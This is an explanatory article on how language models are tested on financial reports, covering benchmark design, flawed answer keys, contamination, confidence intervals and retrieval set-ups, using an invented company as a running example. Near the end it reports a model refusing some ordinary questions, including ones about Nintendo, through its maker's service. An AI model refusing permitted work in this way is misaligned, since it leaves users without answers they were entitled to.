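# Testing language models on summarising and answering questions about financial reports

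## Financial documents and the two tasks

Companies with publicly traded shares must report regularly on their business, and people who read those reports professionally now do part of the reading with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The two main tasks are summarisation, in which the model writes a shorter version of a long document, and question answering, in which it answers a question about the document, such as how fast revenue grew last quarter. Either output can influence a decision to make a loan or buy shares, and a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one. Banks, software companies and academic researchers therefore test the models on documents whose contents they already know and grade the output.

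Most of what outsiders know about the scale of this use comes from regulators. FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, reported in December 2025 that its members' most common use of generative AI was "summarization and information extraction". Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) reproduces FINRA's list of common uses, which also includes question answering. The list had only three entries a year earlier, including summarisation, and Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) counts a dozen additions. Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) reports that by December 2026 a quarter of member firms had told FINRA that they used generative AI, twice the share of the year before.

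The British figure of 86% is much higher, but it covers machine learning of every kind, not only language models (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2026). Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, took it from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Supervisors use language models too. The Bank of England uses them to extract data and answer queries for its own staff, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The adoption figures do not show how much of the work involves company reports, because a brokerage firm that lists "summarisation" may be summarising internal documents, such as its compliance manual.

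### The documents

Most public tests use American filings, which are reports that listed companies must submit to the US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anyone can download them for free from EDGAR, the SEC's database.

The 10-K, the annual filing, describes the business, lists the company's risks and presents a year of audited financial statements. It also contains management's discussion and analysis, or MD&A, in which managers explain the results in prose. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K* describes the MD&A as management's chance to tell the company's story in its own words. The MD&A is therefore the natural section to summarise, but it is slanted because managers choose what to put first.

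Companies file a quarterly report, the 10-Q, for each of the first three quarters of their financial year. Its financial statements are unaudited. The SEC gives the largest companies 40 days after the quarter ends to file it, compared with 60 days after the year ends for the 10-K. Between these reports, companies use the 8-K to announce particular events, such as a major contract. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* gives the usual deadline as four business days after the event. An 8-K may be a page or two long, though companies often attach a full results announcement to it.

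In *LEDGER*, Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026) collected 4,999 annual reports, including the glossy versions with charts and a letter from the chief executive, and found an average length of 138 pages. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 10-Ks at random and found that the MD&A alone averaged about 17,000 words and nearly 490 numbers. Roughly 300 of those numbers appeared only in tables, so a model that handles prose well but tables badly would miss more than half of them.

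After each quarter's results, most large companies also hold an earnings call, a conference call or webcast open to analysts, investors and the press. Managers give a presentation and then take questions. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) use the example of Tesla's call for the third quarter of 2024, which had 29 minutes of presentation and 43 minutes of questions. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 72-minute call produces a transcript of around ten thousand words. Managers' answers to questions are less rehearsed and much vaguer than anything in a filing.

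The remaining material comes from outside the company. Broker research consists of reports by analysts at banks and brokers, usually with forecasts, a share price target and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. It ranges from a short note the morning after results to a very long study of a company the broker has just begun to follow. Financial news is mostly short and often repeats information from a filing or a call. Both mix facts with opinion, whereas a 10-Q table contains only the company's own figures.

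### How a model takes in a document

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a few digits of a number. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including the instruction, the document, and the reply. The annual reports that Moslonka and colleagues collected average 126,274 tokens.

In 2023 the length of these documents was a serious obstacle. Cao and colleagues used one model, GPT-3.5, whose context window held 16,000 tokens, so they had to cut an average of 12,656 words from each MD&A, leaving fewer than 5,000. GPT-4, with a window of 128,000 tokens, could fit nearly every MD&A in full, but an average annual report would have nearly filled it. Windows have since grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens, even in small models that a firm can run on its own machines.

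A single report now fits in a model's context window, but a collection often does not. Three years of annual reports from ten companies come to nearly four million tokens. The usual remedy is retrieval, an automatic search that picks passages from the collection and passes only those to the model. If the search picks the wrong passage, the model bases its answer on it.

Companies also label the figures in their filings with machine-readable XBRL tags, which give each figure's meaning, unit, scale and period. For example, the tags can identify "412" in a column as revenue of 412 million US dollars for a particular three months. Testers like these tags because they supply thousands of correct answers without anyone having to read the reports. Moslonka and colleagues took most of their answers from tags and used commercial data services where tags were missing.

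### An invented extract: Harrow Tools

Real filings are too long to reproduce, so the examples that follow use an invented one. Harrow Tools does not exist. Suppose that its 10-Q for the third quarter contains this table, in millions of dollars:

| | Quarter, this year | Quarter, year before | Nine months, this year | Nine months, year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412 | 380 | 1,196 | 1,090 |
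| Operating income | 62 | 57 | 171 | 168 |

A note some pages later reads: "Revenue for the quarter includes a one-off licence settlement of 20, with no associated cost." The company also leaves its guidance, which is its published forecast for the year, unchanged.

Revenue for the quarter grew 8.4%, from 380 to 412. Without the settlement, revenue would be 392 and growth would be 3.2%. Operating margin, which is operating income divided by revenue, was 15.0% both in the quarter (62 out of 412) and in the same quarter a year before (57 out of 380), so on the reported figures Harrow has kept its profitability steady while growing.

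The settlement had no associated costs, so all 20 went into operating income. Without it, operating income is 42 and the margin is 10.7%, which means profit for the quarter fell by about 25% instead of rising by 9%. The nine-month margin also suggests a decline, at 14.3% compared with 15.4% the year before.

### Why these documents are hard

The first difficulty in the Harrow table is the scale of its figures. "In millions" appears only once, above the columns, and applies to every figure below. A model that finds the right cell but reports revenue of $412, or $412 billion, has done the difficult part and still given a useless answer. Moslonka and colleagues found this kind of error when they gave four models whole annual reports and asked for one figure at a time, each with its scale. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, got 91.4% right. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, which made a systematic error with units,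 got 15.0%. When the task was instead to fill in a fixed form with all 31 figures from a report, Nemotron got 65.5%, which suggests that it could find most of the numbers in the first task too.

A model can also take a figure from a neighbouring column. The extract contains four revenue figures, all true, but only one answers a question about this year's third quarter. A check that only looks for the number in the source will pass the wrong answer 1,196, because that figure appears in the extract.

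Labels cause a similar confusion. Companies use different names for the same figure, such as "revenue" and "net sales", and a familiar term can cover several quantities. The list of figures in *LEDGER* has two versions of shareholders' equity, two of cash and three of long-term debt, which differ in what they include. EBITDA, a popular measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, is not on the list because its definition varies with the reporting standard.

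Repetition mainly causes problems for retrieval. Companies tend to reuse last year's filing as a template, changing the figures and a few sentences. Next year's Harrow 10-Q might describe the tools market in exactly the same words as this year's, and a search that matches similar wording would have little basis for distinguishing the two.

The distance between related facts is probably the hardest problem for summaries. Nothing in Harrow's table points to the note about the settlement, yet the note reverses the meaning of the quarter. A model that draws mostly on the opening pages will miss it. Cao and colleagues found that more than 60% of the sentences GPT-4 copied almost word for word into its summaries came from the first fifth of the MD&A. That might have been good judgement, since an MD&A often opens with an overview, so they shuffled the paragraphs and tried again. GPT-4 still favoured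 whatever came first, while Claude 2 drew evenly on the whole shuffled text. These models are from 2023 and their scores no longer matter much, but shuffling is still a good way to check whether a model selects text for its importance or because it comes first.

### The parts of a test

Tests of both tasks have the same five parts. The source is the document or documents the model may use. The instruction is a question or a request for a summary. The output is the model's response. The tester holds an answer key, which is a reference answer or a list of required points. The marker compares the output with the key, and can be a person, a simple program that matches numbers, or an LLM judge, which is a second language model that grades the output.

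For question answering on the Harrow extract, the instruction might be "What was the operating margin in the third quarter?" and the key would be 15.0%. If the question is about Harrow's dividend, which the extract does not give, the key is an abstention, meaning a statement that the answer is not in the material supplied. Testers include such questions because a model that always answers with a number will eventually invent one.

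A correct summary is harder to define. Two careful analysts asked for fifty words on Harrow's quarter would write different paragraphs, and both might be good. Cao and colleagues gave this as their reason for working without a reference summary. Other testers write a list of points as the key: revenue of 412, growth of 8.4%, the settlement and its effect, and unchanged guidance. The marker then checks whether each point is present, and separately whether everything else in the summary is true. Someone still has to decide what goes on the list, since a lender would surely want the settlement included and a journalist with room for one sentence might not.

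The instruction given to the model deserves as much care as the answer key, because changing it can overturn the results. In the *LEDGER* tests, Ministral-3-14B found 87.9% of the figures when each question named one figure. When asked to extract all 31 figures at once from the same set of reports, it found 41.4% and filled many of the other cells with invented values. A bank that had tested only single questions would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to extract figures in bulk.

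### From short extracts to several filings

Early tests left out most of these difficulties. FinQA and TAT-QA, both from 2021, gave the model a short extract, typically a table with a few lines of surrounding text, and asked for some arithmetic. The model did not have to find the right year's report, because it was given only the extract. TAT-QA has more than 16,000 questions, according to Lin and colleagues. ConvFinQA (2022) turned the questions into a conversation, with each one building on the last.

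The next tests used whole filings. FinanceBench appeared in 2023, followed by DocFinQA, which extended the same kind of question to full-length documents. More recent tests such as Fin-RATE include questions that require information from several filings, from different companies or different years.

The questions have changed along with the sources. SECQUE, one of the newer sets, has only 565 questions, but experts wrote them, and they cover comparisons, ratios, risks and an analyst's reading of the figures. LEDGER has 118,048, which was feasible because a program filled in the company and year in ready-made templates and the answers came from existing data. That method works only for figures somebody has already tagged or tabulated. For example, no tag in Harrow's filing would record that, excluding the settlement, its margin fell to 10.7%.

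## Writing the questions and the answer key

People have to work out answers such as Harrow's 10.7% margin by hand, so the largest test sets consist mainly of questions a program can generate, with a smaller number written by people. Both kinds contain mistakes, and in 2026 outsiders published error counts for several well-known sets.

### Choosing the filings

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) is still the usual point of comparison. Its 10,231 questions come from 361 filings from 2015 to 2023 by 40 companies listed in the United States. Islam and colleagues point out that this tilts the set towards large companies with well-written accounts. A bank that lends to small private firms would learn little from it about the documents its staff read.

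Questions also need to suit the company's industry. Islam and colleagues asked the same 25 questions about 37 companies, and some made no sense for a particular company, such as questions about inventory at a technology company or gross margin at a financial one. A question set built for a single industry avoids this. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) presents one for banks, with 999 rows of financial indicators from 209 documents.

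Testers also have to decide which other documents the model can access. If they supply only Harrow's latest 10-Q, the model cannot take a figure from the wrong year's report. *FinRank* (Mansouri, Saad and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,185 questions on the 10-Ks and 10-Qs of 22 companies. Each question comes with passages that support the answer and hand-picked passages that look right but come from another period, company or part of the filing. Search systems were 13 to 20.5 percentage points worse at telling right passages from wrong ones when the wrong ones were these lookalikes rather than random text.

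### Kinds of question

The Harrow extract can supply an example of each main kind.

| Kind | Question | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | What was revenue in the third quarter? | $412 million |
| Calculate | How fast did it grow on the year before? | 8.4% |
| Explain | Did the business become more profitable? | No: the margin held at 15.0% only because of a one-off settlement, and was 10.7% without it |
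| Absent | What dividend did Harrow declare? | Not in the material supplied |

The answer to a look-up question should specify the unit, scale and period. The answer to a calculation question should also define the measure, since "growth" could include or exclude a settlement. Of the 8,908 FinanceBench questions that Islam and colleagues classified, 66% involve calculating or comparing numbers, 28% require only extraction, and 6% call for a judgement, such as whether a company is capital-intensive. They accept that analysts can reasonably differ on the judgement questions, and that some of their own answers to them are "valid but still contestable".

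Questions with no answer take more work to write than they appear to, because somebody has to confirm that the answer is missing. An absent XBRL tag does not prove this, since the figure may be in an untagged sentence. The answer key also depends on which text the model receives. Harrow's dividend is not in the short extract but could well be in the full 10-Q, so a tester who moves from extracts to whole filings has to check every such question again.

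Some testers try to prevent disagreement through the wording of the questions. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), a leaderboard based on 927 questions, requires each question to have one unambiguous answer and to depend on industry knowledge that the question doesn't state. These requirements are hard to meet together, because two competent analysts are likely to disagree about an unstated convention.

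### The make-up of FinanceBench and some newer sets

FinanceBench has three parts. The 25 standard questions, asked about each of 37 companies, make up 925 entries. Annotators wrote another 1,323 questions about particular companies, with instructions to ask what an analyst would want to know and to avoid pure look-ups. A program generated the remaining 7,983, or 78% of the set. Two annotators copied up to 18 basic figures per 10-K from the financial statements, and the program combined these into ratios and put them into question templates.

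The project recruited 20 annotators with finance backgrounds. Five left early because their work was poor, and the researchers discarded it. A senior analyst reviewed 20 to 25 cases a week from each of the others, about 10% to 20% of their output, and at the end the team rechecked roughly a tenth of the questions people had written. Most entries therefore depend on one person's reading. An error in copying a basic figure would also carry into every ratio the program calculated from it.

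Few people outside the project have used the full set. Patronus AI, the company that led the work, offers 150 questions free for non-commercial use and the rest under licence, according to its *FinanceBench* page. The 150 include 50 from each part, so program-made questions make up a third of the sample, compared with 78% of the full set. A score on the sample therefore doesn't estimate the score on the full set. According to *AgenticRAG* (2026), the sample draws on 84 documents averaging 143 pages.

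Newer sets have fewer questions and much longer keys. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) has 928 research tasks written by experts. Each comes with a reference answer and a rubric, meaning a list of separate checks, which here give points for each step of the working. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) has fewer questions and a longer key for each, with 220 questions and 11,543 yes-or-no checks, an average of 52.5 per question. Zhang, Koyluoglu and their colleagues work at Samaya, which sells an AI research system to investors. Their questions range from a company's headcount to open-ended screens for companies that might gain from a change of government, and filings are the source for only 39% of the checks.

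### Experts, models or tags

Hiring experts is the most expensive way to make an answer key. For *Finance Agent Benchmark*, an earlier version of the Vals AI set, Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues (2025) recruited people with at least two or three years at large investment banks and similar firms. These experts wrote 537 questions, each with an answer, the source documents and a worked solution, and a second expert checked the calculations. For 27 questions from a later version, Zhang and colleagues report that experts needed a median of 20 minutes in the easiest quarter and 60 in the hardest. At 40 minutes each, 500 questions would take more than 330 hours to answer once.

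The flaws that experts introduce into an answer key are mostly matters of opinion. An analyst chooses one peer group or definition and writes the key as though it were the only one. A reviewer who sees the expert's working will probably catch an arithmetic slip, but is less likely to notice that the question has a second reasonable reading. Having the reviewer answer the question without seeing the first expert's answer, then comparing the two, should catch more of these cases, at roughly double the cost.

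A cheaper method is to have a language model draft questions and answers from a passage, and then have a person accept, correct or discard them. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write questions from passages, though to train a search system, not to test one. The weakness of this method is that each question is based only on the passage the model was given. Given Harrow's table alone, a model would write that the margin was 15.0%, and a reviewer who found the arithmetic right would have no reason to look for the note about the settlement. An answer key drafted by a model may also contain misreadings that similar models tend to make, and those models would then get credit for repeating them.

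Tags, the source of most of LEDGER's answers, cost least per question. Models are prone to errors of scale, but Thomson Reuters' *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (2026) reports on research in which tagged input almost eliminated them. An answer key built from tags should have the same advantage. But companies also make mistakes in the tags they file. A sample entry in *FinAuditing* (2025), a test of whether models can find faults in tagged filings, has a reported value of -1284 where the filing's arithmetic gives 1284. A tester who copied that tag into a key would mark a correct answer as wrong.

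Commercial databases have their own conventions. Daloopa, a data vendor, names a financial year after the calendar year in which it starts, so its database lists the year ended March 2023 as 2022. A tester who copies "2022" into an answer key for use with the original filings will make the answer wrong. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) wrote 500 questions for Daloopa about figures in commercial databases. Confusion over periods accounted for 63% of the 46 errors made by the best system they tested.

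### Audits of the keys

Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) checked the public part of FinanceBench with ordinary programs and no language model. The release gives each correct answer twice, in a dataset file and in a set of results files. Of the 51 plain-number answers that could be compared, 15 differed between the two, each by a factor of exactly 100. All 15 were percentages, written for example as 1.9% in one place and 0.019 in the other. An automatic marker that uses 0.019 as the correct answer will fail a model that answers 1.9%.

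The listed page numbers were also one too low, because the file counts pages from zero. This was true in all 187 cases where Tesseract Academy could locate the evidence in the PDF. Anyone who uses the uncorrected numbers to test whether a search found the right page will mark correct results as wrong. The quoted evidence matched the stored page text in all 189 cases. These faults are in the dataset's packaging, and a tester who knows about them can fix them in an afternoon. The audit did not test whether the analysts had read the filings correctly.

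Wrong answers in the key are harder to find, and the people who look for them often have a commercial interest in the result. Primer's *From 90% to 100%* (2026) disputes three of the *FinRetrieval* keys. For Ferguson, a building-supplies distributor, the key was in pounds where the filing reports dollars. The other two disputes concern the financial year at Planet Labs and whether Winnebago's dealer inventory should include motorhomes. All three objections are plausible, but Primer sells a rival system, and it reported 289 right out of 289 after ruling on such disagreements itself.

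The Agentic Analyst, a newsletter by a former hedge fund analyst, has audited three question sets. It found that 11 of the 500 answers in *FinRetrieval* (2.2%) were wrong, mostly through slips such as transposed digits or a decimal comma read as a decimal point. It found errors of analysis in 12% of the public questions in BigFinanceBench, including a reference answer that gave a fund's managers more than the total profits.

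The result for FrontierFinance was far worse. The auditor read all 220 keys and judged 163 of them faulty, 75 so badly that a correct answer would fail. The auditor is also a competitor of Samaya, and says so. Some of the faults are easy to confirm from the examples:

- A question about Molson Coors asks for the volume of beer sold, but 52 of the 53 essential data checks are for net sales.
- A question dated October 2025 asks for Simon Property Group's debt "as of the latest reported quarter", and all 64 checks use the quarter that ended in March.
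- Another asks for the top ten quantum computing companies without defining "top", and requires a particular list that leaves out IonQ.
- For Norwegian Cruise Line, 191 of 199 checks reproduce one analyst's debt model cell by cell, including assumptions that another analyst might reasonably have set differently.

To test its audit for bias, The Agentic Analyst mixed 73 answer keys it considered defective with 20 it considered sound, removed the labels, and gave them to two models from rival companies, GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For each key, one agent argued that it was defective, another defended it and a third ruled. Both models found problems in 67 of the 73 flagged keys and in 5 of the 20 controls. If the auditor had flagged keys at random, the models would have found problems at about the same rate in both groups.

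The models disagreed about how many of the 73 problems would make a correct answer fail. GPT 5.6 Sol classified 54 that way and Claude Opus 5 classified 29, with only 26 in common. When the auditor reran 20 cases unchanged, Claude gave the same classification in 19 and GPT in 11. The claim that many keys contain errors is therefore fairly well supported, but the figure of 75 fatal errors is not. Even the 26 in common would be 12% of the whole set, which is a lot for a leaderboard that reports scores to one decimal place.

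The Agentic Analyst also notes that every system on the leaderboard scores worse in the categories with more faulty keys. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because low scores and faulty keys would occur together even if neither caused the other. For example, screening companies against a vague description is hard for a model, and writing a fair key for that task is hard for a person.

Samaya does not appear to have replied in public. Zhang and colleagues concede that two analysts might give different and equally valid answers to the screening questions, but argue that these differences even out over a large number of questions. Random errors would even out, but these errors may not all be random. The 220 questions came from a pool of about 4,500, and Samaya kept the rest partly for its own development work, so its system may have been developed using keys written in the same style. Averaging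 over more questions would not remove any advantage this gave it.

Academic work on flawed questions and answer keys is mostly about benchmarks in general. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a method for finding flawed questions at scale, and sorts them into ambiguous questions, wrong keys and faulty grading, such as a marker that rejects "4.00" when the key is "4". All three occur in the finance test sets. But the detailed audits of those sets have come largely from companies and individuals with their own products, so a bank choosing a test would benefit from reading twenty or thirty of the keys itself.

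### Old documents and hindsight

A model may be able to answer a question from its training data, without the filing. FinanceBench stops at 2023, so the training data of any current model could include both the filings and the 150 public questions. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately trained on 100 of the questions, which leaves at most 50 for a fair test of their model. The standard check, which has to be repeated for every new model, is to ask the questions without the documents. GPT-4-Turbo got 9% right that way in 2023.

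Recent documents are less likely to be in a model's training data, but only for a while. Bigeard and colleagues told their experts to concentrate on documents from 2024 onwards, which most models of the time had not seen in training, but models trained since then may well have. Keeping the questions private protects a test for longer. Vals AI publishes only 27 of its 927 questions, licenses 450, and bases its scores on another 450 that it keeps private. But outsiders can't audit a private answer key, and the faults in FrontierFinance came to light because Samaya published everything. A bank testing models for its own purposes can simply write questions on filings that came out the week before.

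Web access creates a different problem because models can use hindsight. One FrontierFinance question, dated 9 September 2024, asks what each possible result of that November's US election would mean for markets. A model that searches the web in 2026 can find out who won and what markets did next, then use that information in its forecast. The marker only compares the text with the key, so this model can score higher than one that uses only information available on the question's date.

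Zhang and colleagues say that Samaya gave every system the date of the question and told it to research as of that date. The Agentic Analyst reports that the leaderboard's public software instead tells the model to answer as if it were 1 March 2026. Samaya modified that software for its own tests, which might explain the difference. Either way, most systems were only told the date, and their search tools could still return pages published after it. Samaya's own system did have a date cut-off built into its search of the company's index.

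A model can also lose marks for using information published later. Suppose Harrow corrects last year's third-quarter revenue from 380 to 376. A model that finds the correction will calculate growth of 9.6%, which will be marked wrong if the key was written from the original filing. Supplying a fixed set of documents avoids both problems. If the test has to include web search, the date limit should be set in the search tool as well as in the instruction.

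### How many questions, and how many runs

Suppose that a model answers 138 of 150 questions correctly, or 92%. Another 150 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and a confidence interval shows how different it might plausibly have been. The Wilson interval is a good choice for scores near 100%, where simpler formulas can run past the top of the scale. For a share *p* of *n* questions it is

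(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 150, this gives about 86.5% to 95.4%. Getting an interval half as wide takes about four times as many questions.

A second model with 132 correct, or 88%, has an interval of 81.8% to 92.3%, which overlaps the first model's. The overlap alone does not settle which model is better, because both answered the same questions and the tester can compare their answers one by one. If their results differed on only six questions and the first model was right on all six, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. If they differed on fourteen and the first model won ten to four, chance would produce such a split about 18% of the time, so the ranking would rest on weak evidence. The scores are 92% and 88% in both cases, so a reader cannot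 distinguish them on a leaderboard that publishes only totals.

The interval also doesn't account for errors in the answer key. If 2.2% of the key's answers are wrong, as in *FinRetrieval*, a model will lose marks for answering correctly on about three of the 150 questions, which is half the gap between the two models.

A long rubric does not make up for a small number of questions. FrontierFinance has 11,543 checks, but a system that opens the wrong filing can fail dozens of them at once, so the effective number of independent questions is closer to 220. If scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, a system's average would be uncertain by about 4 points either way. In the post announcing the set, Samaya described it as large enough to compare systems "with statistical significance" and put its own system 1.6 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. The paper by Zhang and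 colleagues reports a lead of 6.8 points for a version of the system that works longer on each question. A gap of that size is less likely to be due to chance, but the doubts about the answer keys remain.

A model can give different answers to the same question, and repeated runs help deal with this source of error. The differences grow when the model has search tools, because one run may try a different search term, open a different filing and continue from there. The Agentic Analyst reran the same questions on the same system, and about ten checks changed. The FrontierFinance leaderboard used one run per system, whereas Vals AI runs every model three times and reports the average with a standard error.

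Running a model three times on 150 questions still gives a sample of 150 questions. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used FinanceBench among other sets, averaged the runs within each question and then treated the question as the unit of analysis. More runs make the score on those 150 questions steadier, but if the questions happen to suit one model, that model will come out ahead every time.

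## How the model receives the document

A model may answer a question about Harrow's margin correctly when the tester pastes the right page into the prompt, but incorrectly when it has to find that page among thousands. Readers can't always tell from published rankings which method produced a score.

### Four set-ups

In the easiest set-up, the tester gives the model only the passages that contain the answer, known as the gold context. The model has nothing to search for, so a wrong answer points to a mistake in reading or arithmetic, or to a bad answer key. Islam and colleagues tested models on FinanceBench this way in 2023, alongside more realistic set-ups, and presented the gold-context results only for reference. The method depends on the tester choosing the right passages. Giving the model only Harrow's table, for example, would leave out the note about the settlement.

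The tester can instead put the whole filing in the context window. The model then receives the note along with a hundred or more irrelevant pages, so this tests whether it can pick out what matters from a long text. This takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the entire filing for each question. Software can avoid most of that work when many questions concern the same document, and Moslonka and colleagues cut the processing by a factor of about 21 this way.

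A collection too large for the model's context window requires retrieval. The score then depends on the search as well as the model, and even a model that reads perfectly will fail if the search returns the wrong year's report.

An agent is a model that can use tools repeatedly and decide what to do next. It might search for Harrow's filings, open the latest 10-Q, look for "operating income", and then search again for anything unusual in the quarter. Ordinary retrieval searches only once. Using an agent is the closest set-up to how an analyst works, but its errors are the hardest to diagnose, because the agent can choose a poor search term, open the wrong filing, misread a table or give up too early.

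### Retrieval step by step

In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) used a deliberately simple retrieval system to test twenty models on annual reports. Software first splits each report into 1,000-token passages. Each passage repeats the last 200 tokens of the one before, so a sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one of them. The reports average about 168,000 tokens, or roughly 210 passages each.

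The software then builds the index by using a separate model to convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the software ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. The top five go into the prompt with the question, so the language model receives about 3% of the report.

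The answer can be lost at any of these steps. Splitting might separate Harrow's table from the words "in millions" above it. Ranking favours passages that resemble the question, and a question about operating margin resembles the table far more than a note about a licence settlement. Keyword search, the older alternative, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It would find the note easily if the question mentioned a licence settlement, but someone who doesn't know about the settlement won't mention it.

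Passing on more passages is an obvious remedy, but Spörer tried ten instead of five and saw no gain worth the extra cost.

### Measuring the search

Testers can score the search separately, before any model writes an answer. Recall@K is the share of all the relevant passages that appear among the top K results:

Recall@K = relevant passages in the top K / all relevant passages

Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, measures how far down the list the first relevant passage comes. For each question the tester takes 1 divided by that passage's rank, then averages over all the questions. Suppose a search over Harrow's full 10-Q gives these results:

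| Question | Ranks of the relevant passages | Recall@5 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was third-quarter revenue? | 1 and 7 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| What was the margin without the settlement? | 2 and 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Did Harrow change its guidance? | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The revenue and margin questions have the same Recall@5, but only the revenue question can be answered from the top five passages. Both revenue passages give the figure of 412, so the model needs only one of them. The margin question needs both the table at rank 2 and the note at rank 9, and the model never receives the note. MRR doesn't account for the note, because it uses only the rank of the first relevant passage. For questions that draw on several passages, a better measure is how often the search returns all the information needed for the answer.

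The same problem affects the search results for *LEDGER*, the collection of 4,999 annual reports. Moslonka and colleagues set three tasks on 494 of the reports to test search methods and small models that a firm can run itself.

| Task | Best system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the pages that give a figure | ColBERT | Recall@5 of 0.370, MRR of 0.475 |
| Extract one figure from the whole report | Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4% found |
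| Extract all 31 figures at once | Qwen3.6-27B | 77.2% found |

ColBERT, which compares the question with each page token by token, did better than plain keyword search, whose Recall@5 was 0.265. A Recall@5 of 0.370 means that the top five results included 37% of the relevant pages, not that the search failed on 63% of questions. A company's revenue can appear on many pages of its annual report, and Moslonka and colleagues counted every page that mentioned the figure in context as relevant, although one such page would usually be enough to answer the question.

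Even so, the results differ sharply from those of the second task, which used the same 10,000 questions. Given the entire report, Qwen found more than 90% of the figures without any search. For a look-up question about a single known report, a firm may be better off skipping retrieval and paying for the longer prompt. In the 31-figure task, 85.7% of the values Qwen supplied were right.

### Financial Touchstone: reading and searching compared

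Spörer's test set, Financial Touchstone, measures how much poor search harms the final answers. It uses the same six questions for each annual report, covering key financial metrics, cash flows, revenue, revenue growth, business segments and the company's legal form. The first version had 2,878 questions on 480 reports. According to the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025), the best of eleven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 91.6% right, compared with 82.8% for people. Two-thirds of all errors came from the search.

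The 2026 update tests twenty models on 2,967 questions about 495 reports. Every model received the same five passages for each question, so any difference between their scores comes from how they read the passages. When the passages contained enough information, the models answered correctly 77.9% of the time on average. On the 575 questions where the passages didn't, accuracy was 12.0%.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 88.4% against 82.8% for people, but its score leaves out the 575 questions on which the search failed. The people had to find the information themselves, so their score includes any mistakes they made in looking for it. Claude got 12% to 13% of the 575 right, and including them lowers its score to about 74%. On this evidence, the best model reads annual reports better than people do, but the model combined with this simple search does worse than people. Spörer's annotators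 were told to double-check everything and had no time pressure, so analysts at work might score lower than 82.8%.

In the update, retrieval accounted for 48.9% of failures and comprehension for 44.7%. Spörer attributes the shift towards comprehension failures to those added models that were weaker at comprehension. For Claude Opus 4.6 alone, the published figures imply that retrieval still caused nearly two-thirds of the errors. Retrieval accounts for a larger share of a better model's errors because the model makes fewer comprehension mistakes, while a fixed retrieval system keeps failing on the same questions.

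Some of the apparent reading failures may be due to the answer key. Only two of the twenty models matched the key's answer to a question about Unilever's business segments, although the passages contained it. The key listed five areas in which Unilever hoped to grow, such as prestige beauty and plant-based foods. The passages also gave the company's three formal reporting segments, including home care, and many models named those instead, as an accountant probably would have.

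A more elaborate search can create new problems. In a follow-up study, the St. Gallen researchers used a language model to extract the facts from each report, link them in a map and write summaries of related groups. Searching this map raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but the rate of invented information rose by 6.1 points. The summaries seem to have confused the model at times.

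The service used to reach a model can affect whether it answers. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 20 of the questions when Spörer used its maker's own service, but answered all 20 when the same requests went through an intermediary. Eight of them concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, but six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Refusals were very rare overall, but a bank should test a model through the same service that its staff will use.

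### FinanceBench from 2023 to 2026

In the best-known result from 2023, Islam and colleagues put 360 filings in one shared search index and asked GPT-4-Turbo the 150 public FinanceBench questions. It got 19% right. Fortune (2023) reported 29 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which leaves 101 questions unanswered. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, also got 29 right but gave 104 wrong answers, so it would have misled its users about five times as often.

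In most of its failures, GPT-4-Turbo declined to answer, which is sensible when the search has returned the wrong pages. A better search might have prevented many of these failures.

By 2026 scores of around 90% were common. In *AgenticRAG*, Microsoft researchers gave GPT-5-mini tools for searching a collection, finding words within a document and opening it at a chosen line. Each search could try up to five wordings of the query, and the model had up to fifteen rounds before it had to answer. It got 92% of the 150 questions right, three fewer than the 94% it got when given the gold page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.8% with the same tools. The agent used an average of 114,800 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search.

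Systems that are given the text and don't search do about as well as those that search. *Mint-Agent* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 91.3% for its own 27-billion-parameter finance model, which answered in a single turn from supplied material. The best general-purpose model in the comparison scored 90%, with two fewer correct answers.

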